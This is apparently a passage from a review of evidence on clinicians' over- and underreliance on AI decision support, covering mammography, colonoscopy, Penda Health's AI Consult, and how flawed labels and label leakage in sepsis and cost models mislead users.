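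A later test sometimes shows whether a clinician was right to follow the advice. Michigan Public (2026) interviewed a clinician in Nairobi who credited an AI tool with helping her catch a possible heart defect in an infant. She referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed the defect. Most advice that clinicians accept does not lead to such a definitive check.

### Mammography before and after modern AI

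Radiologists in the United States began using computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, in the late 1990s. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton, Taplin and colleagues, 2007) compared clinics before and after they adopted the software. Radiologists correctly cleared 90.2% of women without cancer before adoption and 87.2% after. Biopsies rose by about 20%, with no clear increase in the number of cancers found. One would expect these results if radiologists were following false marks.

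Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, found no benefit from later versions of the software. Radiologists detected 85.3% of cancers with it and 87.3% without it. Those who worked both ways detected a significantly smaller share of cancers with the software, perhaps because they searched unmarked areas less carefully. Neither study recorded what radiologists thought before they saw the software's marks, so the researchers could not separate errors that the software caused from errors that radiologists would have made anyway.

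Modern AI has done much better in the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned women to AI-supported screening or the usual reading by two radiologists. The AI scored each mammogram so that most needed only one reader, and it marked suspicious areas. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in the full analysis of 105,934 women, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. AI reduced their reading workload by 44%.

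The trial also checked for omission errors by counting interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds. If low AI scores had led radiologists to miss many cancers, more women in the AI group should have had interval cancers. The rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so a large increase is unlikely but a small one is possible.

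Random assignment makes MASAI strong evidence about the overall effect of AI-supported screening. The trial can't separate overreliance from justified agreement in individual readings, because the AI could have led radiologists to miss some cancers while helping them find more. It also didn't measure overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

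### Colonoscopy without AI after months of using it

Reliance on AI might also make clinicians worse when they work without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for this effect at four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible polyps during colonoscopy. The study compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after.

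Before AI was introduced, 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients examined without AI, a relative fall of about a fifth. The fall was statistically significant, but the study had no comparison centres that never introduced AI, so the cause could have been another change over those six months, such as in which patients came for colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?* therefore classes the result as a signal that needs further testing.

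The endoscopists performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, up from 795 in the first, and may have been more tired or hurried. They found adenomas in 25.3% of the patients they examined with AI, compared with 28.4% before they had it. AI usually increases detection. In a randomized trial by Repici and colleagues, it raised the rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. The low rate with AI suggests that a change in patients or working conditions may have reduced detection both with and without AI, although a loss of skill that AI partly made up for would produce the same pattern.

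Even if AI did cause the fall, the endoscopists may not have lost any skill. They might have searched less attentively because they were used to the software pointing things out. If so, a short period without it might restore their performance. The study could not distinguish these explanations, and it did not test whether endoscopists accepted wrong advice. A stronger test would randomly assign some endoscopists to use AI for several months and then compare everyone's performance without it.

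### AI Consult at Penda Health

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a supervised internship, see most of its patients. Penda's AI Consult tool uses the language model GPT-4o to review their notes as they work. A green response means no concern, and a yellow one offers advice that the clinician can choose to read. A red response opens a warning that she must acknowledge, but she can then leave her decision unchanged.

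*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 57 clinicians who had AI Consult with 49 who did not, over almost 40,000 visits. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and employed some of the researchers. Independent physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI Consult.

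The tool also ran invisibly for clinicians in the comparison group, so the researchers knew which alerts those clinicians would have seen. At first, the tool's last response was still red in 35% to 40% of visits in both groups, which suggests that clinicians who saw the alerts often ignored them. Penda then coached the clinicians who saw alerts and showed each one how their rate compared with their colleagues'. Their rate fell to 20%, while the comparison group's stayed at about 40%.

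That campaign treated a lower rate of visits left in red as better, even though a visit also stays in red when a clinician correctly rejects a red alert. The table shows how often physicians found an error for each final colour, including colours the clinician never saw.

| Final response | Diagnostic errors | Treatment errors | Errors in ordering tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% | 29.4% |
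| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% | 32.5% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% | 30.7% |

The colours were informative about diagnosis and treatment but not about tests. The physicians found no error in more than half of the diagnoses left in red, so a clinician who ignored such an alert could well have been right. A third of the treatments that received a green response contained an error, and a clinician reassured by the green could have missed it. The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error, so these proportions are approximate.

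#### Following and ignoring the advice

Two later studies came closer to measuring reliance. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. This time, clinicians were offered no extra incentives to use the tool. Those who had it wrote better notes, and reviewers more often considered their diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% in the other group, and the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment.

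An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It rated the advice mostly or entirely safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 716 cases. At least 634 of these involved advice the panel had rated safe and appropriate, since it rated the advice otherwise in only 82 cases. Underreliance was therefore probably much more common than overreliance in this sample.

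This design can separate overreliance from justified agreement better than a simple log can, because the reviewers judged both the advice and the clinician's response. But they saw only what was in the record, and a clinician may have had a good reason that she did not write down. They also reviewed only red alerts, so they could not count omission errors caused by a reassuring green response.

The other study provides more direct evidence of overreliance. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024, when Penda used an earlier version of the tool. Physicians judged that the model had given actively harmful advice in 115 visits. In 67 of these (58%), the harmful recommendation appeared in the final notes. In 118 visits, the tool also helped clinicians fully remove a risk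 present in their initial notes.

Those 67 cases are among the best available evidence that clinicians accept harmful advice from a language model in routine care. Some are probably not automation bias, because the clinicians may already have planned to do what the model recommended. The cases also do not show how many patients were harmed. Across all visits, clinicians left their notes unchanged 62% of the time, so they did not simply adopt whatever the model suggested.

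The count also depends heavily on who decides what is harmful. Korom and colleagues describe an earlier audit in which Penda's own staff reviewed 100 visits from 2024 and found no unsafe advice. At the rate the outside physicians later found, about 8 of those visits would be expected to contain harmful advice, and the chance of finding none would be less than one in a thousand. The two groups of reviewers probably used different standards, although the visits may also have differed.

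### Checking advice against the patient

Most of the Penda evaluations relied on reviewers who read clinicians' notes. A language model can improve notes without improving care, for example by prompting a clinician to write a fuller explanation for the same wrong treatment. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, addressed this by having physicians examine the same patients.

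Researchers enrolled 660 patients at two clinics in Nigeria. For each patient, a community health worker wrote a care plan, received feedback from a language model and could then revise the plan. A physician examined the patient separately and later compared the two plans without knowing which was revised. A software error always put the original plan first for the early patients, so the researchers used only the later 491 for this comparison. Patients also had laboratory tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary tract infections. The health workers' plans did not affect anyone's treatment.

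The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and nearly all said the feedback was helpful. Academic physicians who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. The tests showed no significant increase in detection of the three conditions. Higher ratings from people who read only the notes are therefore weak evidence that patients received better care. The better-looking records at Penda may still reflect better care, since the tools, staff and patients there were different.

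The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient, and the health workers followed about a third of them. They were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's, even though they had instructions to treat the feedback as potentially flawed.

This study separates overreliance from justified agreement better than the other studies in real clinics described here. The researchers knew each health worker's first answer and could judge the changes against an independent standard. But that standard was mostly another clinician's opinion, and the physician may have heard something from the patient that the health worker had not. The health workers also knew their plans would not be used, which may have made them less careful.

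Some researchers argue that clinicians' rejection of good advice will become the greater danger. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports on a *JAMA* essay by Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors, who expect physicians to make care worse in some areas by overriding AI that is more accurate than they are. Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations, and two of the co-authors have financial interests in medical AI. The expert panel's review of red alerts at Penda fits their argument. In Nigeria, however, the model's recommendations were about as likely to move the health workers' prescriptions away from the physicians' choices as towards them, so accepting all of its advice would not have solved the problem.

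## Audits of labels, codes and comparison groups

A doctor who follows a wrong alert may be trusting a system that works as its developers intended. If the developers chose a poor label, the system can do well in every test against that label and still mislead its users. The audits described here examined systems and equations, so they show what kinds of error clinicians would have to detect but do not measure clinicians' trust or their ability to detect errors.

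### A perfect score against a faulty label

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 admissions, and physicians who review the charts find that 100 of the patients had sepsis. Billing staff gave a sepsis code to 60 of those 100 and to 20 patients without sepsis. Developers use the code as their label and build a model that reproduces it perfectly.

| | Code and alert | No code, no alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
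| Sepsis on chart review | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| No sepsis on chart review | 20 | 880 | 900 |

The model scores 100% against its label, but it misses 40 septic patients and raises 20 false alerts when checked against the charts. It is right in 940 of 1,000 cases (94%), while a model that never raised an alert would be right in 90%.

More training data would not help, because the model already matches the label. A better model would score worse against that label. If it flagged exactly the 100 patients who had sepsis, it would catch only 60 of the 80 coded patients and appear to raise 40 false alarms. A hospital that compared the two models by the code would choose the current one, which misses 40 septic patients.

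The errors would probably follow a pattern. The billing staff might have missed sepsis mainly when doctors wrote "pneumonia with kidney failure" without the word "sepsis". If such a patient triggered no alert, a doctor who knew only that the model had scored 100% would have a reason to move on, but knowing how the developers had chosen the label would give the doctor a reason to look again.

Real codes can be about this unreliable. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A Scalable Workflow to Build Machine Learning Classifiers with Clinician-in-the-Loop*, asked three clinicians to agree on the diagnosis in roughly 100 intensive care test records for each of four diseases, and compared the codes with their answers. They used the F1 score, which penalises both missed and false cases:

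F1 = 2 × true positives ÷ (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

The codes in the invented hospital would score 120 ÷ 180, or 0.67. The real codes scored between 0.65 for cancer cachexia, a severe wasting condition, and 0.86 for lupus nephritis, a kidney disease. The researchers deliberately included many records on which the codes and an early model disagreed, so the codes would probably do better on ordinary records. They also cite a study in which up to 18% of patients coded for pulmonary embolism did not have it. Ghassemi, Naumann and colleagues (2018), in *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health*, note that a pneumonia code could mean only that someone screened the patient for pneumonia.

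Developers often know that their label is imperfect. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed 15 data scientists, seven of them in healthcare, about how they choose what to predict. The data scientists usually had to use existing data. They wanted a label that was valid, simple, cheap, usable elsewhere and easy to predict, and they sometimes replaced a label that failed one of these criteria. Ease of prediction is a risky reason to choose a label, because a billing code may be easier to predict than the disease.

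### Health cost as a label for health need

Many US health systems use algorithms to find patients with complex needs who would benefit from extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited a widely used one that predicted the cost of each patient's care as a label for need. Sick people generally cost more to treat, but US health systems spend less on Black patients than on White patients with the same need, partly because Black patients have less access to care.

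Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one receives $10,000 of care in a year and the other, who struggles to get appointments, receives $7,000. A model that predicts both amounts exactly will rank the second patient as needing less help. Comparing its predictions with the bills would reveal no error.

The researchers compared the scores with signs of uncontrolled illness and found that, at the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* estimates that correcting this disparity would raise the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

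The researchers also trained new models on the same patients' records, changing only the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the group with the highest predicted risk when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

### Epic's sepsis model

Epic Systems, a US company that makes electronic health record software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it several times an hour. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's medical centre.

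*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic's model had an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 0.63. The AUROC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition above a randomly chosen patient without it, so random guessing would achieve 0.5 and a perfect model 1. At the hospital's threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalizations but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. Only about 12% of the hospitalizations with alerts involved sepsis. Alerts could have made the most difference for septic patients who had not received antibiotics in time, but the model identified just 183 of them, or one for every 38 hospitalizations with an alert.

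Epic had reported much better results, which *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* gives as 0.76 to 0.83, compared with a pooled figure of 0.65 from independent studies. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a University of Michigan researcher attributed the disagreement to the label. He said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that the company had defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The Michigan team's own label combined public health surveillance criteria with codes that counted only if the patient also had signs of organ failure and abnormal vital signs or blood tests.

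Cull and colleagues, at another institution, also used diagnosis codes to define sepsis and obtained an AUROC of 0.83, which fits this explanation. The patients and the timing of the predictions may also have differed, which limits the comparison.

#### Inputs that reflect what doctors already suspect

The first version of the model also used antibiotic orders as inputs, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. This is a form of label leakage, in which a model's inputs reveal the outcome it is meant to predict. Ghassemi and colleagues give the extreme example of a very accurate but useless model that predicts death when staff have just turned off the ventilator.

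In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues measured how much Epic's model depended on such information. They examined 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. In 85% of the septic cases, doctors had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The researchers calculated the model's performance three times, each time excluding more of its later predictions.

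| Predictions included | AUROC | Septic patients flagged | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any of those orders as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before doctors had acted, the model was no better than chance. About 5% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, the same as among all patients. Even a model that did not use doctors' orders would probably show some of this decline, because less information is available early in a stay. The method may also have understated the model's performance, because it used each patient's highest score, and patients whose doctors acted early had fewer scores.

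Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, said in a news release that her team suspected some of the model's data encoded clinicians' suspicion of sepsis. A spokesperson for Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that hospitals with other workflows had published evidence of better patient outcomes. Cull and colleagues, for example, reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis in hospital after their alert was introduced. But they used billing codes to identify septic patients, and staff who pay more attention to sepsis may also code milder cases, which would lower the death rate even if care had not improved.

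Leakage could reinforce a doctor's mistake. Suppose she wrongly suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics. Her order raises the sepsis score, and she takes the resulting alert as independent confirmation. If she knew that antibiotics were an input, she would have a reason to discount the alert.

#### The revised model and its new label

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Epic trained it using Sepsis-3, a consensus definition based on clinical data, and hospitals could adjust it with their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original on the same patients. The range was 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before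 doctors appeared to recognise sepsis. When hospitals set the threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, however, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. More than 100 organisations were still using the original model in August 2025.

The new label also has a weakness, because it depends partly on what doctors ordered. The researchers counted a patient as septic only if she had organ failure, a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. If everyone missed her sepsis and she was never treated, she counted as not septic, and an alert for her counted as a false alarm. An alert might also prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics for a patient whose organ failure has another cause. Those orders could make the patient count as septic, so a commission error would be recorded as a correct alert.

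Wong and colleagues acknowledge that alerts may have influenced their labels in this way and inflated the model's apparent accuracy. They found no significant change in sepsis rates after the revised model was introduced, which suggests that its alerts did not add many sepsis labels. But all four systems had previously used the original model, whose alerts might already have added some.

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by running the revised model without showing its scores to clinicians. They compared the scores from 198,494 encounters against three definitions of sepsis.

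| Definition | Main use | Encounters counted as sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 (1.2%) | 0.94 |
| Sepsis-3 | Research and model development | 5,832 (2.9%) | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 (2.0%) | 0.85 |

With the same model and patients, one sepsis definition yielded more than twice as many cases as another. SEP-1 gave the highest AUROC, but alerts were most often correct under Sepsis-3, partly because it yielded the most cases. Doctors can therefore learn very little from a hospital's accuracy figure if the hospital doesn't name the definition.

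Dutta and colleagues conclude that performance did not degrade significantly when they excluded predictions made after doctors had recognised sepsis, but their results were mixed. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, excluding predictions made after the first lactate order reduced the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75, although a measure of how often alerts were correct improved.

Even an accurate prediction of when a patient will meet the Sepsis-3 definition could come too late. Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, showed 153 clinicians vignettes based on eight real cases. On average, the clinicians recommended starting antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the definition (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8). At one threshold, the model that Dutta and colleagues tested gave a median warning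 of 3.4 hours, so many of its alerts might arrive after a careful doctor would have begun treatment. However, every vignette described a patient with sepsis, and clinicians might wait longer when they must also avoid treating people without it. A label closer to the treatment decision would need clinicians' input, which the developers of Sepsis Watch, a system at Duke University Hospital, sought for their own label.

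### Models that reconstruct a definition

When developers calculate a label from certain measurements and also give the model those measurements, the model can score almost perfectly by learning the calculation. *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling* (Hagmann, Schamoni and Riezler, 2023) demonstrated this with records from 620 intensive care patients in Mannheim, Germany.

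The researchers began with a standard score for liver failure, which runs from 0 to 4 and depends only on bilirubin, a substance that builds up in the blood when the liver fails. A bilirubin of 3 milligrams per decilitre, for example, always scores 2. They trained a neural network to predict the score from 43 measurements, including bilirubin, and it was right 97% of the time. They then replaced every patient's bilirubin with the average value. The network predicted a score of 0, meaning no liver failure, in 99.7% of cases, and its accuracy fell to 76.3%, about the same as predicting 0 for everyone.

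A doctor could apply the bilirubin rule without a neural network. The network would be most useful for a patient whose bilirubin nobody had measured, but it had learned almost nothing that would help with such a patient. If a hospital's software replaced the missing value with an average, as the researchers did, the patient's liver would look healthy. A doctor who had heard that the system was 97% accurate might then see no need to measure bilirubin.

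Hagmann and colleagues also describe a way to find such inputs. They fit simple models to different combinations of measurements and look for the smallest combination that reproduces the label almost exactly. Then they add other measurements that would normally help predict it. If these now contribute nothing, the smaller combination probably defines the label. Bilirubin alone explained 100% of the variation in the liver score, while a model with four other measurements and no bilirubin explained 26%. The method also works on a finished model's outputs, so a hospital could use it without seeing the developer's training data.

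For Sepsis-3, the input "suspected infection" explained 98% of the variation. Without it, the remaining inputs explained 6%. Sepsis-3 also requires organ failure, but nearly every patient with a suspected infection in this intensive care unit had that too. An infection was recorded as suspected when doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so a model given this input would largely reproduce the doctors' earlier decisions.

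This differs from the ventilator example because doctors have good reason to use bilirubin or a suspected infection in a diagnosis. The problem arises when developers use the same information in the label and the inputs. Hagmann and colleagues suggest keeping the information that defines the label out of the inputs, or training the model to forecast the measurements and then applying the definition to its forecasts. Their experiments covered diagnosis at a single moment, but they expect the problem to affect predictions of future illness too, because a patient's measurements tend to change slowly.

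### Experts who label the same cases differently

Developers who distrust codes and formulas can pay clinicians to label cases, but clinicians often disagree. For *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (2023), Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues asked 11 intensive care consultants in Glasgow to label the same patient records. They trained a separate model on each consultant's labels, then ran all 11 models on records from a different hospital.

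The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which allows for the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters agree on 70% of cases and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.4. Pairs of the Glasgow models had an average kappa of 0.255. Agreement was lower on which patients were ready for discharge than on which were likely to die. A patient could therefore be classified as ready to leave intensive care or not, depending on which consultant had labelled the model's training data.

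Developers usually combine several experts' labels by majority vote, which hides the disagreement. Sylolypavan and colleagues got better results when they first excluded consultants whose labels a model could not learn to reproduce. That removes careless labelling, but it could also remove good judgement, because the labels of a consultant who considers each patient's circumstances may be harder to reproduce than those of one who always applies the same crude rule.

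Disagreement also affects what counts as an error. If a panel is evenly split on whether to discharge a patient, a doctor who rejects the model's advice may simply agree with half the panel. Counting her decision as underreliance would treat a difference of opinion as a mistake.

### Race in kidney-function equations

Doctors usually estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter poorly. For decades, the standard equations also took into account whether the patient was Black. Race was a comparison variable because it determined which group's typical relationship between creatinine and kidney function the equations applied to the patient.

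For a man with a creatinine above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, a widely used equation from 2009 was:

filtration rate = 141 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if Black

The last number raised a Black patient's estimated kidney function by about 16%. The developers had included it because, in their data, Black participants had higher measured kidney function on average than other participants with the same creatinine. Some attributed this to greater muscle mass, but the evidence was weak, and an average difference between groups may not apply to an individual.

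The coefficient could delay treatment. In the United States, patients can start accumulating waiting time for a kidney transplant once their filtration rate is 20 or lower. The table shows the results for a 60-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.4.

| Equation | Recorded as Black | Not recorded as Black |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 21.5 | 18.5 |
| 2021, without race | 19.8 | 19.8 |

He would qualify under the older equation only if the hospital had not recorded him as Black, even though his blood test and kidneys would be the same either way.

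Many US laboratories printed both results on their reports, one for African American patients and one for everyone else. This made the comparison variable far easier to see than the label of a typical prediction model, and clinicians and medical students did challenge it. But it remained in standard use for about two decades, so being able to see it was evidently not enough for clinicians to get it changed.

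In 2020, the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force that included kidney specialists, other clinicians and patients. It considered 26 approaches and in 2021 recommended a new equation that does not use race. Researchers had refitted the equation because deleting the race coefficient from the old one would have underestimated Black patients' kidney function by more than the new equation does. The task force also encouraged wider use of cystatin C, another blood marker, which can make the estimate more accurate.

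The new equation still makes errors. *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Inker, Eneanya and colleagues, 2021) found that it underestimated Black participants' filtration rate by a median of 3.6 and overestimated other participants' by 3.9. The older equation overestimated the rate in both groups, by 3.7 for Black participants and 0.5 for others. An overestimate can delay a referral or a transplant, while an underestimate can lead a doctor to withhold a drug or give too low a dose. Deciding which error to accept requires clinical and ethical judgement as well as statistics, which is a good reason to involve clinicians and patients in choosing comparison variables.

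### Choosing comparison patients at the bedside

Clinicians can also choose a comparison group for a particular patient. Frankovich, Longhurst and Sutherland (2011), in *Evidence-Based Medicine in the EMR Era*, describe a 13-year-old girl with lupus at Stanford's children's hospital. She had severe protein loss through the kidneys and an inflamed pancreas, and her doctors worried that she might develop a blood clot. They found no good studies on whether to give a patient like her a blood thinner, which can cause dangerous bleeding.

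Doctors searched the hospital's records for children with lupus and found 98, of whom 10 had developed clots. Clots were more common among children with complications like their patient's, and the doctors began treatment within a day of her admission.

The estimated clot rate depends on which children count as similar to the girl. Among all 98 children, about 10% had clots. Suppose 12 of them had shared both of her complications and 4 of those 12 had developed clots. The rate would be 33%, which is more relevant to her but much less certain, because one case more or fewer would change it by about 8 points. Her doctors could see this trade-off because they knew what they had searched for, but a doctor who received only a score of 33% could not.

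Stanford later offered a consultation service for such questions. *Using Aggregate Patient Data at the Bedside via an On-Demand Consultation Service* (Callahan, Gombar and colleagues, 2021) describes its first 100 requests. A clinician submits a question and must decide which patients, treatments and outcomes to compare, with help from a team that includes a physician and data specialists. The team then searches the records and reports the results to her, so she does not need to know how to program.

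This alone does not make the results reliable. Doctors may have given one treatment mainly to sicker patients, so the treatment could look harmful even if it helped. The search also relies on codes, which have the problems described earlier. The published experience shows that clinicians can help choose a comparison group during routine care, but it does not test whether those who do are better at spotting a misleading result than colleagues who receive the same report ready-made.

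### What a list of inputs can reveal about a label

An explanation can show how a model reached its output, but not whether its label was a good choice. A model that predicts sepsis and one that predicts whether a hospital will bill for sepsis could list much the same inputs, such as a fast pulse, a fever and rising creatinine, so even an accurate list would not help a doctor tell the two models apart.

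The cost algorithm, for example, did not use race as an input, so a list of its inputs could not have included race. The list could have included previous diagnoses and hospital visits, which are sensible signs of both cost and need. The researchers could see the bias only when they compared the scores with a separate measure of illness.

Examining a model's inputs has sometimes exposed a bad label. In the pneumonia example, the strange effect of asthma showed that the model had learned which patients died after treatment, whereas doctors needed to know which patients would be in danger without it. Hagmann's method also examines inputs. If bilirubin alone accounts for a liver score, or a suspected infection alone accounts for a sepsis label, the label must nearly restate that input.

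The other two clues are harder to spot than the asthma one. A doctor would expect bilirubin to matter in liver failure and infection to matter in sepsis, so a list headed by either would probably reassure her. She would become suspicious only if she knew how the developers had defined the label. The same is true of antibiotic orders in Epic's original model.

It also matters when clinicians see a model's most influential inputs. Zhang and colleagues showed these to clinicians during model development and removed those the clinicians considered irrelevant. This can catch a bad input, but would miss a bad label if the inputs were sensible. It also showed the clinicians a pattern across many patients, whereas a doctor on a ward sees a list for one. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) similarly argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health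 care* that explanations can help developers audit a model but are unlikely to show a clinician whether an individual prediction is right.

Software could state the label next to the score, for example by replacing "sepsis risk: 64%" with "chance of a sepsis billing code: 64%". Doctors could read this just as quickly, and it would tell them what the model predicts, which a list of inputs does not. The experiments on explanations described earlier tested heat maps, annotations and written rationales, but none tested a plain statement of what the model had learned to predict.

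## Experiments that give users a say in how a model is built

A clinician who helped choose a model's label would know what the model predicts without reading it on the screen. She might also remember which other labels the team rejected and why. This could help her catch more of the model's errors, but there are also reasons to expect her to defer to it more.

### Knowledge or ownership

Suppose a surgeon sat on the committee that chose billing diagnoses as the label for a sepsis alert. Months later, she sees a feverish patient with pneumonia and failing kidneys, but no alert appears. She remembers that the model was trained on billing diagnoses, which often miss such cases, so she investigates anyway. The knowledge prediction is that people who choose a model's criteria know its weak points and are better at challenging it.

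The ownership prediction is that users who have a say in how a model is built accept its outputs more readily because they feel it is partly theirs. If the surgeon had argued for the billing codes, she might be slow to admit that they had caused the model's errors. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) mentions a similar mechanism, in which people who can adjust a model's predictions may come to feel that the final decision is theirs. Kornowicz and Thommes (2024), in *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?*, suggest that people who have put time and effort into a choice may also rely on the model to justify it.

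Researchers could test the two predictions by having half of a group of doctors each choose the criteria for a model, then pairing each of them with one of the other doctors, who would use the same model. The quality of the advice could then not explain a difference between the paired doctors' decisions. The table shows invented results that would support each prediction.

| Group | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
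|---|---|---|
| Doctors given a finished model | 80% | 50% |
| Doctors who chose the criteria, if the knowledge prediction is right | 80% | 30% |
| Doctors who chose the criteria, if the ownership prediction is right | 90% | 65% |

Both predictions could be partly right. If knowledge lowered the acceptance of wrong advice by 20 points and ownership raised it by 15, the researchers would see a drop of only 5 points and might conclude that neither mattered much.

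The wrong advice would also have to come from the criteria, as the surgeon's missing alert does, rather than from errors researchers planted.

The researchers would learn more if they added a group of doctors who were told the criteria but had not chosen them. If these doctors caught as many errors as the doctors who chose the criteria, a hospital could get the same benefit by telling everyone on the ward what the model predicts, which would be much cheaper than putting them all on a committee.

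### Choosing who selects the inputs

Kornowicz and Thommes studied one part of a model's criteria, its input variables. Their 216 participants were members of the British public, not clinicians. Each did 20 medical tasks, predicting whether a patient had cardiovascular disease, and 20 football tasks, working out from match statistics whether the home team had won. Participants earned £0.20 for each correct answer.

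In every task, participants saw 12 pieces of information, with the six that the AI used highlighted. They gave an answer and rated their confidence in it. If the AI disagreed, they saw its advice and could switch. The researchers told 107 participants that an expert, an algorithm or the two together had selected the AI's six inputs. The other 109 chose among these three methods themselves. The inputs and the advice were the same under every method, so the methods differed only in who participants believed had selected the inputs.

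Participants who could choose preferred to involve an expert. They picked the expert and algorithm together in 48% of their choices, the expert alone in 32% and the algorithm alone in 20%. They chose the expert alone more often for the medical task (37%) than for football (28%).

These preferences did not affect how participants responded to advice. They switched to the AI's answer in 45% of 2,669 disagreements, and neither the selection method nor the opportunity to choose it made a significant difference. However, the estimated effect of choosing is imprecise. Its 95% interval runs from 19% lower odds of switching to 69% higher, so the experiment could have missed a moderate ownership effect.

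The experiment was also a weak test of both predictions. Participants chose who would select the inputs, not the inputs themselves, and everyone could see which six the AI used. Participants who chose the expert therefore knew no more about the model than anyone else, and a single choice on an instruction page gave them little reason to feel that the model was theirs.

#### Whether participants could recognise wrong advice

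Kornowicz and Thommes measured reliance and state that they were not concerned with whether it was appropriate. Their averages still show how well participants distinguished right advice from wrong, because each task had only two possible answers. Whenever a participant and the AI disagreed, exactly one was right.

| In disagreements | Medical task | Football task |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 53.0% | 69.4% |
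| Participant switched to the AI's answer | 53.9% | 37.8% |
| Participant's final answer was right | 50.0% | 45.6% |

These figures imply that participants in the medical task accepted about 54% of both the AI's corrections and its errors. In football, they accepted about 38% of the corrections and 37% of the errors. They showed almost no ability to tell when the AI was wrong, and they followed it more often in the medical task, where its advice was less reliable.

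Participants received no feedback and did not know how accurate the AI was, so they had little besides their own confidence to guide them. Each 10-point drop in confidence on a 0-to-100 scale made them about 5 percentage points more likely to switch.

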